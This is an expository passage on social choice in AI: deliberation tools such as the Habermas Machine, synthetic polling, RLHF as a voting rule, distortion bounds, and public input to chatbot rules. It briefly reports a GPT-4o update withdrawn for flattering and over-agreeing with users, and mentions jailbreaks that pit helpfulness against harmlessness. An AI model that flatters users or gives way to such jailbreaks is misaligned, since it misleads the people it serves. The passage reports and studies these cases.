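3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the 16 drafts, judging by what that person wrote. This is a *reward model*, a model trained on human comparisons to score text.
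4. The software counts the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and picks a winner.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce a few statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the software counts their real rankings in the same way.
6. Participants privately criticise the winning statement. The models use the criticisms to draft and select revised statements, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

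Each question takes about 15 minutes. Both counts use the Schulze method, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and sets aside the weakest majority in a three-way cycle. Under this method, adding near-copies of an option doesn't split its support, which is useful because a language model asked for 16 drafts may well produce several that hardly differ. Suppose three people in a group of five like the same compromise, but each ranks a different version first. If only first choices counted, a rival draft ranked first by the other two would win.

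### What the experiments found

The researchers collected all their data from 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom between January and August 2023. They built the system on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 that is far weaker than today's models.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement that the group preferred, but they were amateurs. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest margin, and the comparison didn't include a round of criticism. People tended to like longer statements, and the machine's were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer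 as summaries and no more likely to include the minority view.

The criticisms improved the statements. In three larger experiments, participants preferred the revised version 64% to 68% of the time. People might favour a text because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a version of the system that hadn't seen the criticisms. Participants still preferred the statements that took the criticisms into account.

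Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, the equivalent of one person joining the larger side in one of every five groups. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't rise among people who only read one another's opinions. But it seems to have risen similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so a good compromise text may matter more than who writes it.

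Minorities gained influence over the group statements when these were revised, but tended to lose support within their groups. The researchers used another language model to place every opinion and group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, then estimated how much each side had influenced the statement. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But the majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of rounds, compared with 20% to 26% for the minority.

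Most participants came from an online recruitment site. Only one trial, with 200 people recruited by the Sortition Foundation, used a sample that matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social background. Its participants discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. They liked the statements about as much as earlier participants had, and agreement rose again. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions.

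| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The statistical evidence is strong only for the first two. Opinion on Brexit didn't change. The participants heard from no experts and received no briefing, so a majority for easier asylum after a few minutes of writing is weaker evidence of considered opinion than the changes in Dallas. *Democratic AI is Possible*, a 2024 paper on standards for such systems, also notes in its example description of the Habermas Machine that the system assumes participants are already informed.

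There is still little evidence from outside this team. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, acknowledges that there has been relatively little testing of how well language models support deliberation. Newer models probably write better drafts, but the prediction step may not improve as easily. When the team replaced its specially trained models with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model given only instructions, the results seemed to get worse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they distrusted the technology. This reluctance could keep many sceptics from joining a panel on rules for AI.

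### A thousand people at once

A language model can read a thousand opinions at once and write a statement for the group, but nobody could easily check whether the statement reflected those opinions, and it might be too bland to be useful. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. People could check the text at every stage.

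However, combining results in stages can magnify a minority's influence. If each stage simply followed its majority, a view could prevail with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. This would be very unlikely if people were assigned to tables at random, but not if they sat with their friends or neighbours.

### Objections to the machine as mediator

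Cohen and Kugelberg object that people may see a statement as objective because a machine wrote it, and so accept a slant they would have noticed in a human mediator's work. The experiments give this worry some support, since outside raters thought the machine's statements were less likely than the human ones to express the writer's own opinion. Tessler and colleagues tested for slant and found that 96% of group statements fell within the range of the members' own opinions, and that groups which saw more statements leaning one way were not significantly more likely to move that way. This is reassuring, but a test that uses a single scale from disagreement to agreement can't detect a statement that leaves out an important argument. In a later essay, the team proposes showing people the rankings that the software predicted for them, so that they can correct mistakes.

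Spang and Coeckelbergh object that people can have unequal stakes in a question. The simulated election gives everyone's predicted ranking the same weight, so in a discussion of asylum policy a refugee counts as much as someone the policy will never affect. The designers can reply that the round of criticism lets the refugee explain what she would lose, and that the revised statements gave minorities extra weight. But a minority in these experiments was the side with fewer people, and the people with most to lose may be in the majority or may not be taking part. The designers could also change the counting rule to give some participants more weight. An earlier version of the system used scores for how strongly each person would approve of a statement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that such scores require comparing one person's strength of feeling with another's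 and may reward people who exaggerate.

Another objection is that approving a text isn't deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus conflicts with Habermas's theory, which doesn't make consensus the goal of discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement without sharing a single view, since they may accept it as a fair account of where they still disagree. The essay's 2026 version, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it.

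That is a sensible aim for a mediator, but it doesn't fit the measurements well, because the experiments asked participants whether they *personally agreed* with each statement. Also, if people endorse a text as a fair summary of their dispute, a government or an AI company can't cite that endorsement as support for a policy.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The designers concede that private mediation spares people the pressure to please others but gives them little chance to build the trust they may need to carry out what they agreed. The warmer feelings between Republicans and Democrats in Dallas came from a weekend together, and the Habermas Machine experiments don't show that written statements can produce them.

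### A short list instead of a single statement

A single statement may have to be vague to win everyone's approval. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes choosing a short list of statements that represents different groups in proportion to their size. Wieliczka used the method of equal shares to choose projects in this proportional way, but it had a fixed list to choose from. No ballot could list every statement that someone could write.

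The method therefore uses a language model to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement, and to write a new statement that a given number of people would rate as highly as possible. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people, and the procedure is as follows.

1. Ask the model for a statement that makes the 20th-highest rating among the 100 people as high as possible.
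2. Predict everyone's rating of it, assign the statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Do the same with the remaining 80 people, then with 60, 40 and 20.

If 60 people want chatbots to forget their conversations and 40 want chatbots to remember them, the first group gets three statements and the second gets two.

If the model answers every question correctly, no group of 20 or more people can all rate some statement at least 8 out of 10 while all rating the statements they were assigned below 8. The same holds for any other rating level. To see why, suppose there were such a group and such a statement. When the procedure first set aside one of the group's members, the whole group was still available, so the model could have chosen the group's statement, which at least 20 people rated 8 or more. The statement it chose had a 20th-highest rating at least as high,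 so everybody assigned to that statement rated it 8 or more. That includes the group's own member, which contradicts the assumption that all members rated their assigned statements below 8.

The guarantee protects groups whose members agree with one another. The last 20 people might have little in common except that they were not chosen earlier, and the best available statement might suit them badly. Real models also make mistakes, though Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia proved in 2025 that a version of the guarantee still holds when the models' answers are approximately right.

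Fish and colleagues tested the method in a survey on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer both kinds of question. Of 100 participants, 93 felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements. This is encouraging, but five sensible statements chosen another way might also have suited most people, so the figure alone doesn't show how much the method contributed.

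A proportional list would give the drafters of an AI model's constitution a good summary of public opinion. It wouldn't itself be a constitution, because its statements can contradict one another. In the example, someone would still have to decide whether the chatbot remembers.

### Simulated respondents

Both systems predict what people would think of a text, but real people write the opinions and can check the results. *Habermolt* (2026) explores delegating more of the work to AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. It points out that a faster mediator doesn't save participants any time, since they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Consultation would take the least effort if everyone were simulated.

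The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, tested how well this works. It surveyed its own panel three times from January to April 2026, with 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 respondents, and created a *digital twin* of each respondent, an AI model instructed to answer as that person would. Each twin had a profile that included the person's age, race, income, religious attendance, party and past votes. It also had 71 other answers the person had given in a 2025 survey and an AI-written analysis of what the profile implied. The twins answered one question at a time and could see their earlier answers.

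Smith (2026) found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that even with all this help, the twins were wrong by an average of about 12 percentage points over nearly 300 questions. A random sample of just 11 people would, on average, be wrong by about as much on a question that divides the public evenly. Surveying more people would make that sample more accurate, but adding more twins doesn't help in the same way, because they all depend on the same model and share its mistakes, like the jurors in the first section who all relied on the same misleading evidence.

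The table gives some of the larger errors reported in Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) and *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026).

| Answer | Real adults | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| I usually sleep seven to nine hours | 54% | 31% |
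| I have visited ten or more other countries | 13% | 1% |
| I approve of President Trump's performance (January) | 37% | 46% |
| I approve of President Trump's performance (April) | 34% | 46% |

The errors were worse for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) also finds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. The twins put Trump's approval among Democrats at 7% in January and 8% in April, close to the actual 6% and 5%. They put his approval among Republicans at 88% both times, when it was 72% and then 69%. Republicans were the group whose opinions had changed, and the twins' answers didn't reflect that change.

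Unusual opinions often disappeared. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened with the real respondents. This may be worse than a large average error for a procedure meant to protect minorities, because equal shares and Fish's method can give a small group its fair share only if the group appears in the data.

### Choosing the model, choosing the majority

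Pew also ran the January survey with two models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Their average errors were similar, at 11.4 and 13.3 points, but Pew's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) shows that they simulated very different publics.

| Answer | Real adults | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
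| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| I am dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big national issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Republicans in Congress have an obligation to support Trump's policies (Republicans only) | 38% | 19% | 73% |

Neither model was reliably better. Switching models would have reversed the majority on abortion and on the duties of congressional Republicans. A sponsor could run several models and publish only the result that agreed with its own position, and nobody could expose this without surveying real people. A simulated vote is therefore easier to manipulate than any of the elections discussed earlier.

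Newer models may do better, as Pew acknowledges, but there is some evidence that more powerful models won't be enough. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that newer models and combinations of models didn't solve the problem. Their report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this conclusion. One system they tested came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Pew's twins missed Trump's approval by 9 points in January and 12 in April, so one system's accuracy on a well-known question is weak evidence that it will be accurate on other questions or that other systems will be accurate.

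A simulation could also get the total for every question right and still misrepresent which opinions people hold together. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with a national American survey on 52 attitude questions and found this kind of distortion. It wouldn't affect a simple majority vote, which uses only the totals. But Polis groups people by their combinations of answers, and equal shares depends on which projects the same people support, so both could give the wrong result even if every total were correct.

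Simulations seem to handle new questions worst, and the questions an AI company would ask the public about its model's behaviour are mostly new. Few people, for example, have ever answered a survey question about whether a chatbot should report a user who describes a crime. Pew's method also needed thousands of real people to complete a long questionnaire before it could build their twins, and a company that had recruited those people might as well ask them directly. If the company simulated the public with its own model, it would in effect be using the model's answers to guide how the model should behave.

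Organisers could still use simulations to prepare, for example to find confusing questions or, as the Habermas Machine does, to choose which of many drafts people vote on. Mistakes at that stage may keep a good draft from reaching the participants, but they can still reject the drafts they are shown.

Lafont's objection to blind deference would still apply to a perfectly accurate simulation. Members of an assembly at least take part themselves, whereas in a simulated consultation nobody has considered the question or had a chance to refuse.

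## Training on human feedback as an election

AI companies ask people how their models should behave by paying them to compare pairs of chatbot responses. They then train the chatbot to give more responses of the kind those people preferred. This is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. When people disagree, the training combines their preferences by a rule that resembles the Borda count.

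### How the training works

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure.

1. An annotator reads a prompt, such as a question about a sore knee, and two responses to it, and picks the better one.
2. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every response a score.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it responded before.

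The second step usually uses the *Bradley-Terry model*. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the model predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. For each comparison, the developer calculates a loss, log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

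The drift penalty in the third step matters because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what annotators compared. Without the penalty, the chatbot might move towards strange responses that happen to score well. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(s × r) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the response's score, and s is larger when the penalty is weaker. If s is 10 and one response scores 0.3 points higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by about 20.

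### Why annotators who disagree are voting

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has one true quality and that annotators who disagree are making random errors about it. This is reasonable for arithmetic questions, but if 60% of annotators want blunt medical advice and 40% want gentle advice, the model treats them as one person who wavers between the two. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical user".

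The reward model has no information about who made each choice, so it can't score a response differently for each group. It has to combine the two groups' preferences into one ranking, which makes it an aggregation rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the reward model ranks responses by Borda score if the developer has unlimited data, annotators compare all pairs equally often, and it can give each response any score. A response's Borda score is the average rate at which annotators prefer it to the others.

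The proof uses the fact that, when the loss is at its minimum, the model's predicted average win rate for each response equals the actual one. If the prediction were too low, raising the response's score slightly would reduce the loss, and if it were too high, lowering the score would. Let f(t) be the predicted average win rate of a response with score t, which is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. (This counts a response's comparison with itself as a tie, which doesn't change the order.) The function f is the same for every response and always rises with t, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

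Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority puts A first. The best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C, so the reward model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A to B. If the chatbot originally gave the three responses equally often and s is 10, it will give B about 95% of the time after training.

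If we remove C, which nobody prefers to B, only the comparison between A and B remains, and A wins by 60% to 40%. The method therefore violates Arrow's independence condition. In an election the candidates are at least public, but here the developer's software generates them, and annotators don't know which other responses are in the data.

B is a defensible choice, since everyone ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last. Borda's rule favours responses that most people find acceptable. Critics say this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This step changes the winner from B to A, even though it looks like routine data cleaning. Training then ranks responses by how many majority contests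 they win, and A wins both of its contests.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and under Borda's rule the number of versions can change the result. Suppose we add three paraphrases of A to the example, and annotators choose among the four versions of A at random. Each version of A now has an average win rate of 0.54. B's average falls from 0.70 to 0.52, because four of its five comparisons are now against a version of A, instead of one of two. A version of A therefore wins, even though the annotators' preferences have not changed.

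Procaccia and colleagues proved in 2025 that standard reward training has this weakness and suggested a correction, which Halpern and colleagues describe. Each response gets a weight that depends on how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other candidate. Paraphrases then share one weight instead of each getting a full one. In the example, the four versions of A would together count as one response, and B would win again. The correction assumes that small changes in wording hardly change annotators' choices. It also requires somebody to define how similar two responses are, and the result depends on that definition.

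### Reversing a unanimous preference

Borda's rule always respects unanimity, but a real reward model may not. A reward model can't store a separate score for every possible response, so it calculates scores from features of the text. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that add up a response's features with fixed weights. They proved that the usual training methods can produce a model that scores one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

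*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains how this happens with a small example, to which we add names and numbers. An annotator judges responses by warmth and accuracy and cares five times as much about accuracy.

| Response | Warmth | Accuracy | Annotator's valuation (0.2 × warmth + accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
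| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The annotator ranks them A, C, B. Suppose the two weights in the reward model have a limited total size. To predict that A beats both B and C, the model needs a large weight on warmth. The difference between B and C is so small that predicting it correctly hardly reduces the loss. Training therefore puts almost all the weight on warmth, which leaves C with a lower score than B.

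Real training may set no such limit, but disagreement among annotators has the same effect. When they split on a comparison, a large gap between the two scores raises the training loss whichever response scores higher, so the weights stay small. Fitting the large and frequent differences then makes the model fit small ones less well, including some on which everyone agrees.

Hollender and Kraiczy found that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of a fixed size. Their proofs establish that bad cases exist but don't show how common they are. Better data can help. With fixed weights, the reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all combinations of features evenly and the differences are all the same size, though it may still contradict consistent majorities.

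Another remedy is to change the rule. Ge and colleagues designed one that enforces unanimous preferences and otherwise relies on majority contests, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the standard one. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that the "voters" can be written principles, such as helpfulness and avoiding toxicity, instead of people. In that case, a rule that violates unanimity could score a response lower than another even though it is more helpful and less toxic.

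### How much welfare comparisons can lose

A comparison records which response an annotator prefers but not how strongly. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss with *distortion*. They assign each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any chatbot could achieve to the average utility of the chatbot the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the achievable average utility.

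They assume that each user follows her own Bradley-Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is her utility and β measures how reliably her choices follow it. If β is 5, she picks the response with higher utility 62% of the time when the difference is 0.1 and 99% of the time when it is 1. Her choices therefore carry some information about how strongly she prefers one response to another, but less as β grows.

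Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose β is 5 and there are a hundred possible responses. For 20% of users, one response, A, has a utility of 1 and the rest have a utility of 0. For the other 80%, A has a utility of 0 and each of the rest has a utility of 0.1. When A is compared with any other response, the 20% almost always choose A and the 80% choose the other response 62% of the time, so the overall split is almost exactly even. The other responses also tie with one another. With one comparison per user, a developer can't tell which response is A. A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, so a developer who guesses will usually get only 40% of the possible benefit.

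The table gives the bounds for large β. They assume unlimited comparisons and the same β for everyone.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| RLHF | Between about β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

RLHF does much worse with a drift limit because the limit can rule out the responses that the reward model scored most accurately. Suppose annotators mostly compared responses A and B with C, a popular response that the original chatbot almost never gave. The chatbot can't drift far enough to give C often, so the choice is mainly between A and B, but their scores depend mostly on how each did against C. The reward model may then score B, which a tiny minority loves, above A, which a large majority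 likes a little. If the developer doesn't draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion may have no upper limit.

Gölz and colleagues note that the same problem affects Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices. The top model may be much less useful to the average user than one ranked below it.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

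The *maximal lotteries* rule assigns probabilities to the responses instead of picking a single winner. These probabilities form a lottery that no other lottery can beat, meaning that on average people prefer its draws to the other lottery's at least half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability, so in the earlier example A wins with or without C. In the town board's cycle, the library, park and clinic each get one third. Each option ties with itself, beats one of the others and loses to the third, so no single option has an advantage over the lottery.

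*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to a chatbot. It trains the chatbot without scores, as a player in a game against other possible chatbots, where the response people would prefer wins. In practice, the chatbot plays against versions of itself. Training aims for an equilibrium, at which no rival within the drift limit beats the chatbot more than half the time.

Gölz and colleagues use this property to prove the bound. The function σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and flattens as the difference in utilities grows. Let ℓ be its average slope between 0 and β, which is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β. For any two responses x and y, with average utilities U(x) and U(y), these slopes give

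share who prefer x to y − 1/2 ≤ β × (U(x)/4 − ℓ × U(y)).

Now let x come from the Nash chatbot and y from the best possible chatbot. People prefer the Nash chatbot's responses at least half the time, so the left side can't be negative. The best chatbot's average utility is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash chatbot's. If β is 5, that factor is 2.53, the lowest that any method can guarantee with one comparison per user. The proof doesn't work for RLHF, because the response with the highest Borda score may lose head to head to the best one.

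This guarantee is a worst-case bound for the average user, so it doesn't protect minorities. In the earlier example, Nash learning would always give A, the last choice of 40% of users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound to groups by letting the chatbot respond differently to different users. Every group gets the same guarantee compared with the best single lottery for that group, even if the groups overlap. The paper tests the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. For the group that did worst, the best fixed choice would have been 8% better than what the method gave, compared with 28% better than what ordinary Nash learning gave.

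If the developer knows nothing relevant about its users, grouping them can't improve the worst case. Grouping also doesn't help with questions that need one answer for everybody, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock. The people with the most at stake in that question may be the users' neighbours rather than the users.

### Annotators who vote strategically

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with A, B and C, suppose A's supporters claim to prefer C to B. If slightly more than a fifth of all annotators do this, B's average win rate falls below 0.6 and A gets the highest score. Paid annotators have little reason to organise this and rarely know what the other responses are. The risk seems greater if a company trains on ratings from the public, since a group of users could coordinate their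 ratings.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions under which annotators gain nothing by lying. It assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of known features, that annotators always choose what they prefer, and that the chatbot faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. The chatbot picks between two responses with the probabilities that the fitted model predicts. On average, this affects each user exactly as if the developer drew one annotator at random for each question and followed that person's choice. This resembles the random-ballot election described earlier, which also gives nobody a reason to lie. If the developer instead pushes the chatbot strongly towards the top-scoring response, annotators can gain by lying, because a few false comparisons can change which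 response scores highest.

In theory, drawing an annotator at random can greatly reduce welfare, because a large majority with a slight preference will usually prevail over a few people with a strong one. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited in four sets of human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. But among 2,387 annotators of chatbot responses, some did worse than if the chatbot had chosen at random. This happened under pooled RLHF, under random selection of annotators, and even when the researchers maximised total welfare. They could prevent it by setting a minimum for each person's welfare, but this reduced average welfare.

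### Several reward models instead of one

A developer who knows which comparisons came from the same person can do better than averaging everyone's comparisons together. In the example with the hundred responses, two comparisons per user would help identify A, because the same 20% of people would choose it almost every time while the rest wavered. Halpern and colleagues describe several results in which a second comparison, or even the time someone takes to choose, helps show how strongly people feel.

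The developer can then train a separate reward model for each group of annotators with similar views. The chatbot might show several responses, write one that combines them, let the user choose a group, or pick a group at random each time. Random choice preserves variety in creative writing but would make little sense for a question about drug doses. Halpern and colleagues also warn that adapting a chatbot to each user may reinforce the user's existing views.

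Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a single reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide range suggests that the annotators disagreed or applied different standards. The researchers tested the model on data in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Some *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, work by setting these two aims against each other. When the researchers marked down responses with a wide range of scores, the reward model ranked the jailbroken response higher much less often.

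### Who the annotators are

The result depends on who makes the comparisons, whatever the rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most of the customers are well off and have no use for information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which slightly improves its answers for most customers and badly harms the few who need the money.

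*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives the best-known description of real annotators. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and chose them partly for how well their judgments matched those of its own researchers. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Roughly three quarters were under 35, and none was over 64. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, but to save money OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons.

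The contractors were a very unrepresentative electorate, because there were few of them and OpenAI hadn't chosen them by lottery. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. The contractors also followed OpenAI's written instructions, so their choices reflected the company's views as well as their own.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion surveys. It found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to the views of liberal, educated and wealthier Americans than models without such training did. The annotators may not be the cause, since the models also differed in other ways.

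Researchers have since built more varied collections. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, with details about each person. A developer could use these details to give underrepresented groups more weight, as pollsters do. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that a company already sets everyone's weight when it decides which raters to hire, whether or not it thinks of this as a political choice.

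### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and Ashton (2025) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even a perfect summary of people's preferences would be the wrong thing to train on. A preference doesn't include the reason behind it. One annotator may choose a response because it is kind and another because it is accurate, which matters when a kind response is inaccurate. A single score also treats different kinds of values, such as honesty and loyalty, as amounts of the same thing, although people often have no settled preference between them and work one out only when asked.

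They propose that developers instead train each AI system to meet standards suited to its role, as we expect a doctor or librarian to follow professional norms whatever a particular client wants. The people affected would negotiate these standards.

One reply is that a written standard is bound to leave out a good deal that comparisons capture because, as Halpern and colleagues note, people are much better at recognising a good response than at defining one. Another, which they also make, is that people will disagree about the standards too. Written principles are themselves the product of aggregation, and someone still has to decide what happens when they conflict. If the town board voted on three codes of conduct instead of three buildings, it wouldn't escape its cycle.

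These replies show that standards don't remove the need for aggregation, but they don't show that a reward score measures what is good for people. A developer can accept much of the criticism and still use comparisons, by asking annotators which response better meets a stated standard and treating their choices as evidence about how the standard applies. The criticism is more damaging to the distortion results, which assume that everyone has a definite utility for every response.

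### How far laboratories still rely on comparisons

Wojtowicz and colleagues still describe RLHF as the standard approach for the most advanced models, but human comparisons are no longer the only training signal. In 2022 Anthropic introduced a method in which an AI model judges responses against written principles. Developers now also train models on mathematical and programming tasks that software can check. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 lists human feedback as one of several techniques.

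Human ratings can still change a model's behaviour quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Laboratories seldom publish how much weight they give each signal, so outsiders can't tell how much a current model's behaviour reflects its annotators' choices.

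## Public input to the rules of Claude and ChatGPT

Annotators influence a chatbot by choosing between its responses, but they don't decide its rules. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules and vote on them, then trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. Its partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology. In 2025 OpenAI had about 1,000 people in 19 countries rank chatbot responses and compared their rankings with its own rules for ChatGPT. Both companies published a good deal about their methods and decided for themselves how much of the results to use.

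### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

The Americans voted on Polis, the software Taiwan used for its Uber consultation. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add their own statements (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 1,002 |
| Statements submitted | 1,127 |
| Statements left after moderation | 275 |
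| Distinct ideas selected | 95 |
| Principles in the finished constitution | 75 |

Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The researchers report an average of 34 votes per person, but that figure is the average per statement. A typical person therefore voted on at most 14% of the 275 statements, and Polis had to fill in the missing votes with averages before sorting people into two opinion groups.

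A survey company matched the sample to the adult population by age, gender, income and region, though not by race. It admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read about it in the news in the past four months. In trials without this filter, many people submitted nonsense. The researchers didn't expect the filter to bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker condition than having recently talked and read about generative AI. The filter excluded people who pay no attention to AI, although AI may still affect them.

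The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements. It removed duplicates, nonsense and insults, as well as anything that training on a constitution couldn't bring about, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". According to Anthropic's October 2023 post *Collective Constitutional AI*, a proposal to deny people with criminal records access to the chatbot was also removed. Participants could therefore influence how the chatbot answered, but not who could use it or what the company did with it.

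The researchers then ranked the remaining statements by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies the rates of agreement in the two groups. They set the cutoff so that the public's text would contain 95 ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they feared that training might fail on a very different text. The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it, or 95% of one group and 76% of the other.

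Three people merged similar statements by hand, for example reducing ten statements about objectivity to four. In this kind of training, a grader model picks the better of two responses according to one principle at a time, so a principle that appears twice has twice the influence. Merging removes the advantage of ideas that people happened to phrase in several ways, much as correcting for near-duplicate responses does in training on comparisons. But it also means that an idea many people proposed independently counts no more than one that a single person proposed. The team argued over this, and Anthropic is still unsure that it chose correctly. Anthropic's own constitution kept its repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless".

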